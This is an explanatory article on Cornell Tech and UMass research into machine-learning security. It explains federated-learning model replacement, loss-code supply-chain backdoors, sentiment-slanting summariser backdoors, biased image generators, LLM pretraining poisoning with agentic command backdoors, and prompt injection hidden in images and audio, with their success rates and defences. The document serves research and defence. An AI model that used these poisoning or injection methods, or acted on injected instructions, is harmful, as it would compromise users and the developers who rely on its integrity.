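# Eugene Bagdasarian, Vitaly Shmatikov and the Cornell Tech research on machine-learning security

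## The collaboration and its first attack: backdoors in federated learning (2016–2020)

Eugene Bagdasarian is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who works on the security and privacy of AI systems. He did his doctorate from 2016 to 2023 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. There he began writing papers with Vitaly Shmatikov, a specialist in computer security and privacy, and they continued until 2025. Their papers show how an attacker can give a machine-learning model a hidden second behaviour, at first by tampering with its training and later through its image and sound inputs. The earliest, from 2018, is about models that many people's phones train together.

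Bagdasarian grew up in Tashkent, studied engineering at Bauman Moscow State Technical University and worked as a software engineer at Cisco before starting his doctorate. His advisers were Shmatikov and Deborah Estrin. With Estrin he mostly built software, including a toolkit for recommendation systems and Ancile, which enforces rules on how applications use personal data. He developed the attacks with Shmatikov, and Estrin co-authored only the first. Bagdasarian's CV lists eight papers with Shmatikov. Tingwei Zhang and Rishi Jha, who co-authored the later work on images and sounds, did not work on the backdoor papers. They appear as co-authors only from 2023, when Bagdasarian was finishing at Cornell. He joined Google Research part-time that year and the University of Massachusetts in 2024. Until about 2024 he spelled his surname Bagdasaryan, which is the spelling on his older papers.

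### The terms, on one example

A phone's photo album might use a model to sort pictures into cars, birds, dogs and so on. Sorting is the model's *main task*, which it learned from labelled examples. If someone slipped a few hundred photographs of blue cars, labelled "bird", into those examples, that would be *data poisoning*. If it worked, the album would sort blue cars as birds and everything else correctly. The model would then have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, or *trigger*, which here is blue paint.

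A trigger can also be artificial, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of the picture, but then the attacker has to alter each picture before it reaches the album. A backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger, such as a car's blue paint, is called a *semantic backdoor*. It works on unaltered pictures, so the owner of a blue car sets it off without knowing.

An *adversarial perturbation* leaves the model alone. The attacker takes one photograph and changes its pixels slightly until an untampered model gets it wrong.

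A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, controls and can see. The attacker in the album example wants blue cars classified as birds, controls a few hundred training pictures, and can see neither the other pictures nor the finished model. If any of these changes, the same attack may become trivial or impossible. Much of the later argument over the 2018 paper is about its threat model.

### Federated learning and model replacement

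*Federated learning* trains one shared model on many people's devices while their data stay where they are. Because strangers do part of the training, it gives attackers a better opportunity than data poisoning, which requires a way into the training data. Google and other companies promote federated learning for predictive keyboards, where the training data are whatever people type.

Training goes in rounds. In round $t$ the server picks $m$ of the $n$ participants and sends them the current global model $G^t$. Participant $i$ trains it further on local data, which gives a local model $L_i^{t+1}$, and sends back the difference. The server then moves the global model by a scaled sum of these differences:

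$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

The global learning rate $\eta$ controls how far one round can move the model. When $\eta = n/m$, the new global model is exactly the average of the local models. The server's operator cannot see anyone's data or how a device did its training. Participants' data are meant to differ, since the purpose of federated learning is to produce a model that learns from unusual users.

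In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) assumed an attacker who has joined as a participant. The attacker controls the data and training settings on one or more devices, can change the resulting weights before sending them in, and can behave differently from round to round. The attacker does not control how the server combines updates or what honest participants do. The attacker wants a global model that does its main task as well as before and misbehaves only when the trigger is present.

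The obvious approach is to train on poisoned data and submit the result. It works badly, because averaging dilutes one bad model among many good ones and later rounds wash out what is left. The attack in the paper is *model replacement*, a form of *model poisoning*: the attacker corrupts the submitted weights themselves. Call the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to have $X$. Setting $G^{t+1} = X$ in the averaging formula and solving for the attacker's own submission gives, approximately,

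$$L_m^{t+1} \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t$$

The approximation drops the honest participants' contributions, which mostly cancel one another once the model is close to converging.

Suppose one weight in the shared model is 1.0, the backdoored model needs it to be 1.2, and the scaling factor $n/\eta$ is 100. If the attacker submitted 1.2, the server would add a hundredth of the difference, and the shared weight would only rise to 1.002. The attacker therefore submits 100 × 0.2 + 1.0 = 21. The server adds a hundredth of the difference between 21 and 1.0, which is 0.2, bringing the shared weight to about 1.2. The same happens to every other weight in the model at once. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact factor. In tests where the true value was 100, smaller factors still produced high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not wreck the model.

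### What the experiments found

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated two standard tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, unevenly among 100 participants, and the server picked 10 of them each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars of a certain colour as birds. For next-word prediction, they treated 83,293 Reddit users as participants, using 100 per round, and trained on one month of posts. Here the backdoor made the model complete a particular sentence with the attacker's word, such as suggesting "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". This backdoor is also semantic, because anyone who types the opening words triggers it. The researchers worried that a suggested word might sway someone's opinion of an event, a person or a brand.

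A single malicious update immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100%. Ordinary data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor under the same conditions. The attacker could also plant ten backdoor sentences in one update, with at least 90% accuracy on each, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point.

The backdoor then faded at a speed that depended on the honest participants' data. The car backdoor faded relatively fast because other participants had correctly labelled images of cars in that colour. The planted sentence about pasta from Astoria lasted longer because few people write about that subject, so little data in later rounds contradicted it. A backdoor planted near convergence also tends to last a long time, whereas the large honest updates early in training overwrite one planted then.

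With repeated attacks, 8 malicious participants out of some 80,000 were enough to hold the word-prediction backdoor at 50% accuracy. The number needed for data poisoning differs between versions of the paper. The 2018 text gives 4,000, while the August 2019 revision gives 400 in its introduction and 2.5% of participants, about 2,000, in its results. The abstract of the published version, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020), which appeared at the machine-learning conference AISTATS, gives no figure, only the claim that model replacement "greatly outperforms" data poisoning. Even the lowest figure is fifty times eight, so model replacement clearly needs fewer participants, but any quoted size for the gap needs to be attributed to a specific version.

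"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" attributes the weakness to spare capacity. A modern neural network has far more capacity than its main task requires, and testing it on that task doesn't show what else it has learned.

### Defences and their price

Individual updates in federated learning can leak the data behind them, so a cryptographic protocol called *secure aggregation* normally lets the server compute the combined update without reading any single one. This protects honest users' privacy, but it also prevents the operator from identifying an attacker by looking for an unusual update.

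Inspecting the submitted models would have been of limited help anyway. Over 100 rounds of the image task, with a global model that was already 91% accurate, 28 of the 100 honest participants at least once submitted a model that did no better than guessing. Rejecting inaccurate models would have meant rejecting honest participants with unbalanced photo collections. An attacker can also train the malicious model to resemble honest updates as well as to carry the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues evaded several kinds of anomaly detection this way, though the disguise reduced the backdoor's accuracy for some trigger sentences.

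Other defences change how the submitted models are averaged. Krum, a rule from 2017, selects the one submitted model closest to its neighbours. This made the attack easier, since honest updates scatter widely and an attacker with a tiny share of the participants can place a model where Krum is likely to select it. Taking the median of each weight does blunt model replacement, because one extreme value cannot move a median far. But the median also ignores unusual users, and using it cut word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attack under way.

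The remaining candidate came from privacy research. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can change the outcome of a computation. Formally, a randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one entry and any set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

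A small $\varepsilon$ means that an observer of the trained model learns little about whether a given person took part. Training achieves this by *clipping*, which shrinks any contribution above a fixed size, and by adding random noise. The federated version protects whole participants instead of single entries. Clipping and noise also hamper an attacker who relies on one very large update. In the experiments, the attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round (5%). Tighter clipping and heavier noise stopped it but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

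### Who pays for privacy and robustness

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) examines how the accuracy loss from differential privacy is distributed, since an average loss can hide a large loss for a few people. Omid Poursaeed is a third author of the NeurIPS version. The clearest experiment used MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

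The cause lies in the gradients, the corrections to the weights that each example produces. A random batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each of them. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping shortens long gradients the most, and noise does the most damage where there are few examples to offset it. Clipping alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so the fall to 77% required both clipping and noise.

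The other experiments support the same conclusion but were less well controlled. A classifier of gender from photographs lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which made up 500 of the 30,000 training images, than on lighter-skinned ones. But the darker faces came from a different image collection, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skin colour from that of image source. In a test on tweets, where African-American English was the rare variety, the researchers sped up training by attaching to most tweets an emoji that matched the tweet's class and group, which makes the result hard to apply to real tweets. Results for the federated keyboard model were mixed. With differential privacy it did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about the same for those with larger ones, and much better for people who posted little except emojis and symbols. The mechanism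 is convincing, but the size of the effect in any given application is uncertain. A follow-up paper, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), concerns ways to keep the private model from losing more accuracy on some groups than on others.

If defences harm unusual users most, some of those users might do better with a model trained only on their own data. Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) tested this in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*. They trained a separate model for each of 80,000 Reddit users on only that user's posts and compared it with the federated model on the user's later posts. They did the same for 100 simulated participants in the image task.

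| How the server combines updates | Reddit users whose own model was better | Image participants whose own model was better |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 9.2% | 1 of 100 |
| With differential privacy | 21.2% | 11 of 100 |
| Median | 52.2% | 34 of 100 |

So the defence that best resists model replacement left most keyboard users with a worse model than they could have trained alone, which gave them no reason to join.

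The remedy in the paper needs no change to the server. Each participant adapts the finished federated model on their own device. The simplest method is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model a little longer on local data. Two alternatives guard against overfitting to a small local dataset: one slows changes to the weights that matter most for everybody's data, and the other penalises the adapted model when its outputs differ from those of the federated original. On word prediction, adaptation raised mean accuracy by 2.12 percentage points for both protected models. That more than made up for the 1.42 points lost to differential privacy but recovered only about three quarters of the 2.81 lost to median aggregation, although the paper describes adaptation as making up both losses. Even so, the adapted median model beat the purely local one for 80% of users, up from just under half before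 adaptation. An operator worried about backdoors can therefore keep the defence on the server while users recover most of the accuracy it removes.

### Later criticism and the defences of 2026

Others soon asked whether the 2018 experiments had made the attack too easy. Sun (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, noted that honest participants in earlier studies held no correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. Sun's experiments let them hold such examples, using a set of handwritten characters divided by real writer. The change is fair, and it fits the earlier car backdoor results, in which honest participants' data weakened the backdoor. It matters less when hardly anyone else's data contain the trigger. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun in *Attack of the Tails*, whose subtitle begins "Yes, You Really Can", and supported that claim with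 theory and experiments.

Researchers have since developed new attacks and defences in response to each other, but the results are difficult to compare. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found severe inconsistencies in how studies set up their tests, and judged the evaluation of attacks and defences neither standardised nor reliable. Success rates from separate papers, including those for the two defences that follow, therefore cannot reliably be ranked together.

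In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) call model replacement "less realistic" in practical systems because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over aggregation. This misdescribes the 2018 attack, in which the server averages updates as usual and the attacker sends an outsized update from their own device. The objection is stronger when it comes to detection. An update scaled up a hundredfold is conspicuous to anyone who can read it, and the disguised versions of the attack used less scaling and often relied on several compromised devices in the same round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested the attack only in simulation, never on a deployed keyboard.

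Wehbi and colleagues propose a defence that gives every participant a reputation, lowers it when that participant's updates look abnormal, and weights future updates accordingly. In simulations with traffic signs and up to 30% malicious participants, it kept the attack's success rate between 1.1% and 11%, compared with 23% to 76% for two rival defences. Their attacker adapts only by choosing how much of the local data to poison, which makes it weaker than one that trains to evade the detector.

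In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) assume a stronger attack, in which malicious participants can send any update, including a scaled one. Their method finds the few network layers where updates differ most and groups participants by those layers. It then replaces those layers in a suspect's update with the same layers from a similar honest participant. Attack success stayed below 2.1%, and the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest participants, compared with 31–32% for the nearest comparably effective method. The second result is the more impressive, and it addresses the old complaint that filters exclude unusual participants.

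Both methods require the server to examine each participant's update separately, and FedSurrogate also assumes that most participants are honest. Secure aggregation, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues described it, prevents the server from seeing individual updates. An operator who wants to use either filter must therefore drop secure aggregation or find a way to run the filter inside it. Without secure aggregation, the server can read updates that may leak what people typed.

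## Backdoors through training code and in language models (2020–2024)

A company that trains a model alone, on data it trusts, is safe from model replacement, but it rarely writes all its own training code. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020; published at USENIX Security 2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors by changing only that code. This is a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches victims through code, data or models they take from others.

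### An attacker who never sees the model

The attacker changes the code that computes the *loss*, a number for how wrong the model's answers are on a batch of training examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower this number, so controlling the loss lets the attacker control what the model learns. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker knows the task, the likely kinds of model and the general sort of data, but never sees the actual data, the training run or the finished model. They thought such a change could easily go unnoticed, because the most popular code collections for PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework, had thousands of copies in use and their tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

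The malicious code first computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$ on each batch. It then makes copies of the inputs that contain the trigger, gives them the attacker's labels and computes a second loss, $\ell_{m^*}$, on those. It returns a weighted sum to the rest of the program:

$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$$

The hard part is choosing the weights. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model does badly at its main task and the owner won't deploy it. An attacker who runs the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker has to fix the values before the code goes out, without ever seeing the data and model they depend on.

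Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code work out the weights during training, with an existing method called the *multiple gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA). It takes the gradient of each loss and looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1}\left\| \alpha_0 \nabla \ell_m + \alpha_1 \nabla \ell_{m^*} \right\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_0+\alpha_1=1,\ \ \alpha_0,\alpha_1\ge 0$$

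Suppose the main task's gradient has length 3, the backdoor's has length 1, and the two are at right angles. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients gives the main task a weight of 0.1 and the backdoor 0.9. A small training step with these weights lowers both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the main loss would fall nine times as fast as the backdoor loss.

In practice the gain over fixed weights was modest. The paper compares the two on a model that reads two-digit handwritten numbers and has two backdoors. One trigger makes the model add the digits, so that 73 becomes 10, and the other makes it multiply them, giving 21. The model read 94.5% of ordinary numbers correctly with equal fixed weights and 96.0% with MGDA, a difference of about 1.6 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as 3 or more. Equal weights happened to work tolerably here, but with MGDA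 a blind attacker doesn't have to rely on that.

The largest experiments used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The backdoored models labelled any picture containing the trigger as a hen. A nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel and a toy figure placed in the scene all worked as triggers, with 99% accuracy on the backdoor task. Accuracy on the main task fell from 69.1% to 68.7% at worst.

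A backdoor can also switch a model to a different and more intrusive task. One model counted the faces in a photograph, as a building's owner might to measure occupancy. When a particular pixel was off, its output instead encoded which of four chosen people was in the picture. It identified the person correctly 62% of the time, which is far from dependable but well above the 4% for an untampered model. Its accuracy at counting barely changed. The malicious code also needed the identities of the people in the training photographs, either from the photographs' metadata or by running its own classifier.

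The third example is a semantic backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a film-review classifier label reviews as positive if they mentioned Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. It labeled 98% of such reviews positive, up from 53%, while its accuracy on reviews in general stayed at 91%. One review it labeled positive said that even Ed Wood could have done a better job.

Existing detectors missed the backdoor when the attacker added a term to the loss to evade them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed checking the *computational graph* instead, which is the record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. To compute a backdoor loss, the code must run the model an extra time on the altered inputs, which adds branches to the graph. An expert would inspect the correct graph once and sign it. The training program would then compare its own graph with the signed one at every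 step, since an attack that runs only at some steps can still succeed.

The check assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and cannot tamper with the trusted graph. The first assumption seems more doubtful, because someone who can slip a change into one file of a software project may be able to change others, including the one that does the checking. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way for loss code to alter a model without altering the graph, but they did not prove that none exists.

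### Summaries that are accurate and slanted

The Ed Wood backdoor produces errors that a person reading the review can spot. In *Spinning Language Models*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described a backdoor whose output can still be acceptable. A news article has many acceptable summaries, and an attacker can train a model to choose a flattering one whenever the article mentions a certain name. An attacker can do the same in translation and free text generation, but not in a task with a single right answer.

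The attacker's additional demand, such as that the summary be positive, is the *meta-task*. Ordinary data poisoning doesn't suit it well because the attacker would need many articles that mention the chosen name, each paired with a positive summary, and no such collection exists for a new politician or product. The attack instead uses a ready-made sentiment classifier to score the summariser's output during training, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call *adversarial task stacking*. Training updates only the summariser and leaves the classifier fixed.

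Connecting the two models takes a trick. A summariser gives, for each position in its output, a probability for every word in its vocabulary, whereas the classifier expects actual words. Picking the likeliest word at each position would break the chain of gradients through which the classifier's verdict has to reach the summariser. The classifier, however, turns each word $w$ into an *embedding* $e(w)$, a list of numbers that places words of similar meaning close together. The attack skips the choice of a word and feeds in the average embedding, weighted by the summariser's probabilities $p_i(w)$ for position $i$:

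$$\tilde e_i = \sum_{w} p_i(w)\, e(w)$$

The result is a *pseudo-word*. If the summariser gives "large" a probability of 70% and "impressive" 30%, the pseudo-word lies 30% of the way from "large" to "impressive". A point nearer to "impressive" would score as more positive, so the gradient shifts some probability to that word during training. The summariser can still use any word that suits the article.

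The full loss has four terms. Let $x$ be an article, $y$ its reference summary, and $x^*$ and $\tilde y$ the same pair with the trigger inserted. Let $z$ be the sentiment the attacker wants and $\bar z$ its opposite:

$$\ell = \alpha L_{main}(x,y) + (1-\alpha)L_{meta}(x^*,z) + \tfrac{1}{c}\left[\alpha L_{main}(x^*,\tilde y) + (1-\alpha)L_{meta}(x,\bar z)\right]$$

The first two terms teach the model to summarise normal articles and to be positive about those with the trigger. The bracketed terms keep it summarising properly when the trigger is present and stop it from being positive about everything. MGDA sets $\alpha$, and the main experiments used $c=4$. Without the bracketed terms, 99.5% of the outputs on articles with the trigger counted as positive, but they had almost nothing in common with the reference summaries.

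The main test used BART, a language model with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a collection of some 200,000 BBC articles with summaries. The trigger was the word "Bolshevik". When it appeared in an article, the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures quality by counting the words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. On articles without the trigger, both figures stayed within a point of the original. With 15 other words and names as triggers, the share of positive summaries rose by 8 to 30 points.

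Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that ROUGE does not measure truth, so these figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than the phrase "accurate and slanted" suggests. For one article about West Lothian in Scotland, the human summary described the waste heaps left by old shale mines, while a model with a "success" slant called the area one of the success stories of Labour's election victory. The slanted summary scored 37.0, higher than the untampered model's 32.1. The researchers also did not test whether slanted summaries persuade anyone.

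The attack also failed in about a third of the summaries with the trigger, which were still not positive. Some articles are too grim for a summary to be both coherent and positive, and the effect depends on where the trigger appears in the text. The attack damaged translation more than summarisation. In German-to-English translation, the share of outputs with the chosen sentiment rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but the translation quality score dropped from 39.4 to 32.1. The texts were short, so changing one word could change the meaning.

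Attackers may not be able to give the victim a finished summariser, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested whether the slant survives when the victim does the last stage of training.

| What the attacker supplies | Positive summaries with trigger | ROUGE-1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untampered model) | 41.2% | 41.7 |
| The finished summariser | 65.3% | 40.2 |
| Part of the training data | 53.7% | 40.6 |
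| A general language model, which the victim trains to summarise | 47.6% | 38.1 |
| A summariser, which the victim trains further on clean data | 44.8% | 41.4 |

Poisoned data transferred the slant most effectively, but the attacker had added almost 80,000 slanted summaries to about 204,000 genuine ones. Few attackers could control that much of a victim's data.

The proposed detector needs only query access to the model. It inserts a candidate trigger, such as a company name, into many test texts and measures how much the embeddings of the model's outputs change. A candidate that changes them much more than the others do is suspect. In a test with 40 company names, the detector correctly identified "Twitter". But the defender must think to include the trigger among the candidates, and each additional candidate requires another pass through all the test texts. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored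 language models at scale* (2026) argues instead that a useful detector must assume nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and describes three signs that distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

At the University of Massachusetts, Bagdasarian and three colleagues applied the idea to image generators in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security in 2025). A request for a picture of a president writing a letter doesn't specify the president's hair or tie, so an attacker can choose both and the picture will still match the request. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a dataset that included about 400 poisoned images, which cost between $12 and $18 to make. On varied prompts containing both "president" and "writing", the share of pictures showing a bald president in a red tie rose from 12.0% to 64.6%. The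 score for how well pictures matched their prompts hardly changed.

The backdoor was designed to activate only when a prompt contained both trigger words, which would make it harder to find, but one word sometimes activated it. One model was trained to draw female professors when a prompt contained both "professor" and "cinematic". Prompts with just one of those words still produced the bias 48.8% of the time, compared with 15.3% in a clean model. Naseh and colleagues pointed out that existing methods for removing bias required the defender to know which bias to look for. In *AutoDebias* (2025), Cai, Rahman and colleagues later proposed an automated framework for finding and reducing planted biases.

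### Mithridates and the resistance point

By 2023 researchers had published dozens of backdoor defences, many of which required engineers to overhaul how they trained models. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) doubted that engineers outside large companies would do this for a threat they had never encountered. They examined what such engineers could do with their existing tools, and the paper appeared at the computer-security conference CCS in 2024. The title refers to an ancient king of Pontus who supposedly took small doses of poison to build up immunity.

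Engineers first need to know how vulnerable their models are. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the *resistance point* as the share of poisoned training data at which backdoor accuracy, after rising steeply, begins to level off. In practice, they use the share at which backdoor accuracy is halfway between its lowest and highest values.

Nobody knows in advance which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the method uses a test task that is easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input. A real attacker would gain nothing from a trigger that large, because an adversarial patch of similar size can fool an unmodified model. Realistic backdoors have smaller triggers or more complicated behaviour and should need more poisoned data. The resistance point for the test task is therefore an estimated lower bound on the resistance points for realistic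 backdoors.

Mithridates raises that bound with *hyperparameter search*. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate or the number of examples in a batch, and engineers routinely train many models with different settings to find the most accurate one. Mithridates adds a second goal, low accuracy on the test task. Across five datasets, the settings it found raised the resistance point by 2.5 to 5.3 times and lowered the model's accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the number of poisoned images needed rose from 3 to 16. Four more realistic backdoors became 2.7 to 3.7 times as hard to plant.

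Sixteen images is still very few, and raising the resistance point further reduces accuracy. An increase of about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and a hundredfold increase lowered it by 42. The loss is also uneven, as it was with differential privacy. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats, because they keep a model from learning small groups of examples, whether poisoned or genuine. Mithridates also assumes that the training code is trustworthy, so it offers no protection against the blind attack of 2020.

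The 2023 paper says that no backdoor attack on a production model was publicly known. No confirmed case appears to have become public since, which supports the paper's view that most engineers won't accept a burdensome defence. It is weaker evidence that no attack has happened, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft notes, and a successful attack might go unnoticed.

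### Percentages, counts and large language models

The models in these papers are small by present standards, and the resistance point is expressed as a percentage of the training data. Later work on large language models has questioned whether a percentage is the right measure. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained larger models on proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

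A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Applying the smallest model's percentage to the largest would give an estimate of about 5,400 documents instead of 250. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

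This does not invalidate Mithridates, which compares settings on one dataset at a time, where a fivefold improvement is the same whether measured as a percentage or a count. But the percentage is unreliable when applied to a larger dataset. The finding also affects the paper's advice that engineers can reduce the poisoned share by limiting how much each contributor supplies or by adding trusted sources. Limiting contributions reduces the number of poisoned examples, but adding trusted data only dilutes them, which the evidence from Souly and colleagues suggests achieves little.

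Percentages remain useful for describing how corrupted text degrades a model's general ability to predict clean text, a harm that involves no backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that this damage grew roughly as $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

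Getting 250 documents into a training set may not be hard. Anthropic points out in its account of the study that anyone can publish text online that a developer later collects. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) identified public discussion pages as one place to plant such text. They also built a method for estimating how much planted text survives when developers collect and filter web pages, a step that earlier studies had ignored.

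Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoors would survive *post-training*, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant or agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, put the models through clean post-training and had them work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. When the trigger was an ordinary piece of text from the user's own request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. This is in effect a semantic backdoor. It was far more effective than a rare string planted for the agent to read, which triggered the command on 10.5% of requests in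 the largest model.

The attack was much weaker at lower doses. With the rare string, success in a single run fell from 20% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had reliably produced gibberish. The two studies are compatible, because Hu and colleagues kept the amount of training text fixed and did not test whether the required number grows with it. But 250 documents are evidently not enough for every backdoor. The number needed probably depends on how complicated the hidden behaviour is and how much clean training follows. Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can catch every poisoned document, and think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run.

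## Images and sounds that mislead AI models (2023–2025)

Every attack described so far involves corrupting a model before its users receive it. In 2023 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov began publishing attacks on models that nobody has tampered with. The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation to an image or sound recording, then posts the file on a website or emails it to someone who may give it to an AI model. The attacker doesn't have to take part in training, but each altered file affects only the people who give it to a model.

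The user is the victim in these attacks, whereas in a *jailbreak* users craft inputs themselves to make a model break its rules. A victim may notice if the answer has nothing to do with the picture, which wouldn't matter to a jailbreaker.

### Instructions hidden in a picture or a recording

*Indirect prompt injection* means hiding instructions in third-party content that a model reads while working for its user. Kai Greshake and colleagues described it for text earlier in 2023. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues extended it to images and sounds in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). They pointed out that even a chatbot with no internet access is exposed, because the user may give it a file containing hidden instructions.

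The obvious methods failed. Writing the instruction on the picture, or speaking it in the recording, had no effect on the two chatbots they tested. They also considered making the model's internal representation of the picture match that of the written instruction. But the image and text encoders produce representations too different to match, and success would have erased the picture's own content. They therefore started from the reply they wanted and searched for a perturbation $\delta$ that produces it:

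$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(\theta(q,\; x+\delta),\; y^*\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the chatbot, $x$ the image or sound, $q$ the user's question and $y^*$ the attacker's text. The loss $L$ is small when the chatbot is likely to output $y^*$. The attacker doesn't know the question, so they substitute a plausible one, such as a request to describe the image. The calculation requires full access to the chatbot's weights.

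In the simpler version, the *targeted-output attack*, the chatbot just outputs the attacker's text. One altered recording made PandaGPT, an open model that accepts sound, reply with a phishing message. The other version, *dialog poisoning*, makes an instruction persist. The image makes the chatbot's first reply contain a promise to follow the instruction, and that promise influences later answers because the chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply. One image made LLaVA, an open model that accepts pictures, talk like a pirate. Another made it mention cows while still answering questions about the picture.

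The evidence is a few sample conversations with 7-billion-parameter versions of the two models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these examples proofs of concept and give no success rates. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation. In dialog poisoning, the user can read the injected instruction in the first reply.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) later measured the audio attack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. They knew of no earlier study of it besides the 2023 one. Like the 2023 attack, theirs makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its reply and then act on it, but it disguises the perturbation as natural reverberation. For user requests that the attacker had not prepared for, average success across 13 audio models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. The attack also worked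 on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft. The 2023 idea therefore works for sound, although the attacker still needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one.

According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), the classifiers and filters used in practice against prompt injection examine text and ignore the pixels of an accompanying image.

### Adversarial illusions

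The next paper attacks *multi-modal* embeddings, a component that many systems share. Unlike the embeddings in the work on slanted summaries, which represented only text, these represent several kinds of input. Separate encoders for images, text and perhaps sound produce vectors in a *shared embedding space*. Training pulls matching pairs together, so a photograph of a dog ends up near the word "dog" and a recording of barking.

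*Cosine similarity* measures how close two vectors $u$ and $v$ are by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A program can label a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of possible labels and choosing the most similar label.

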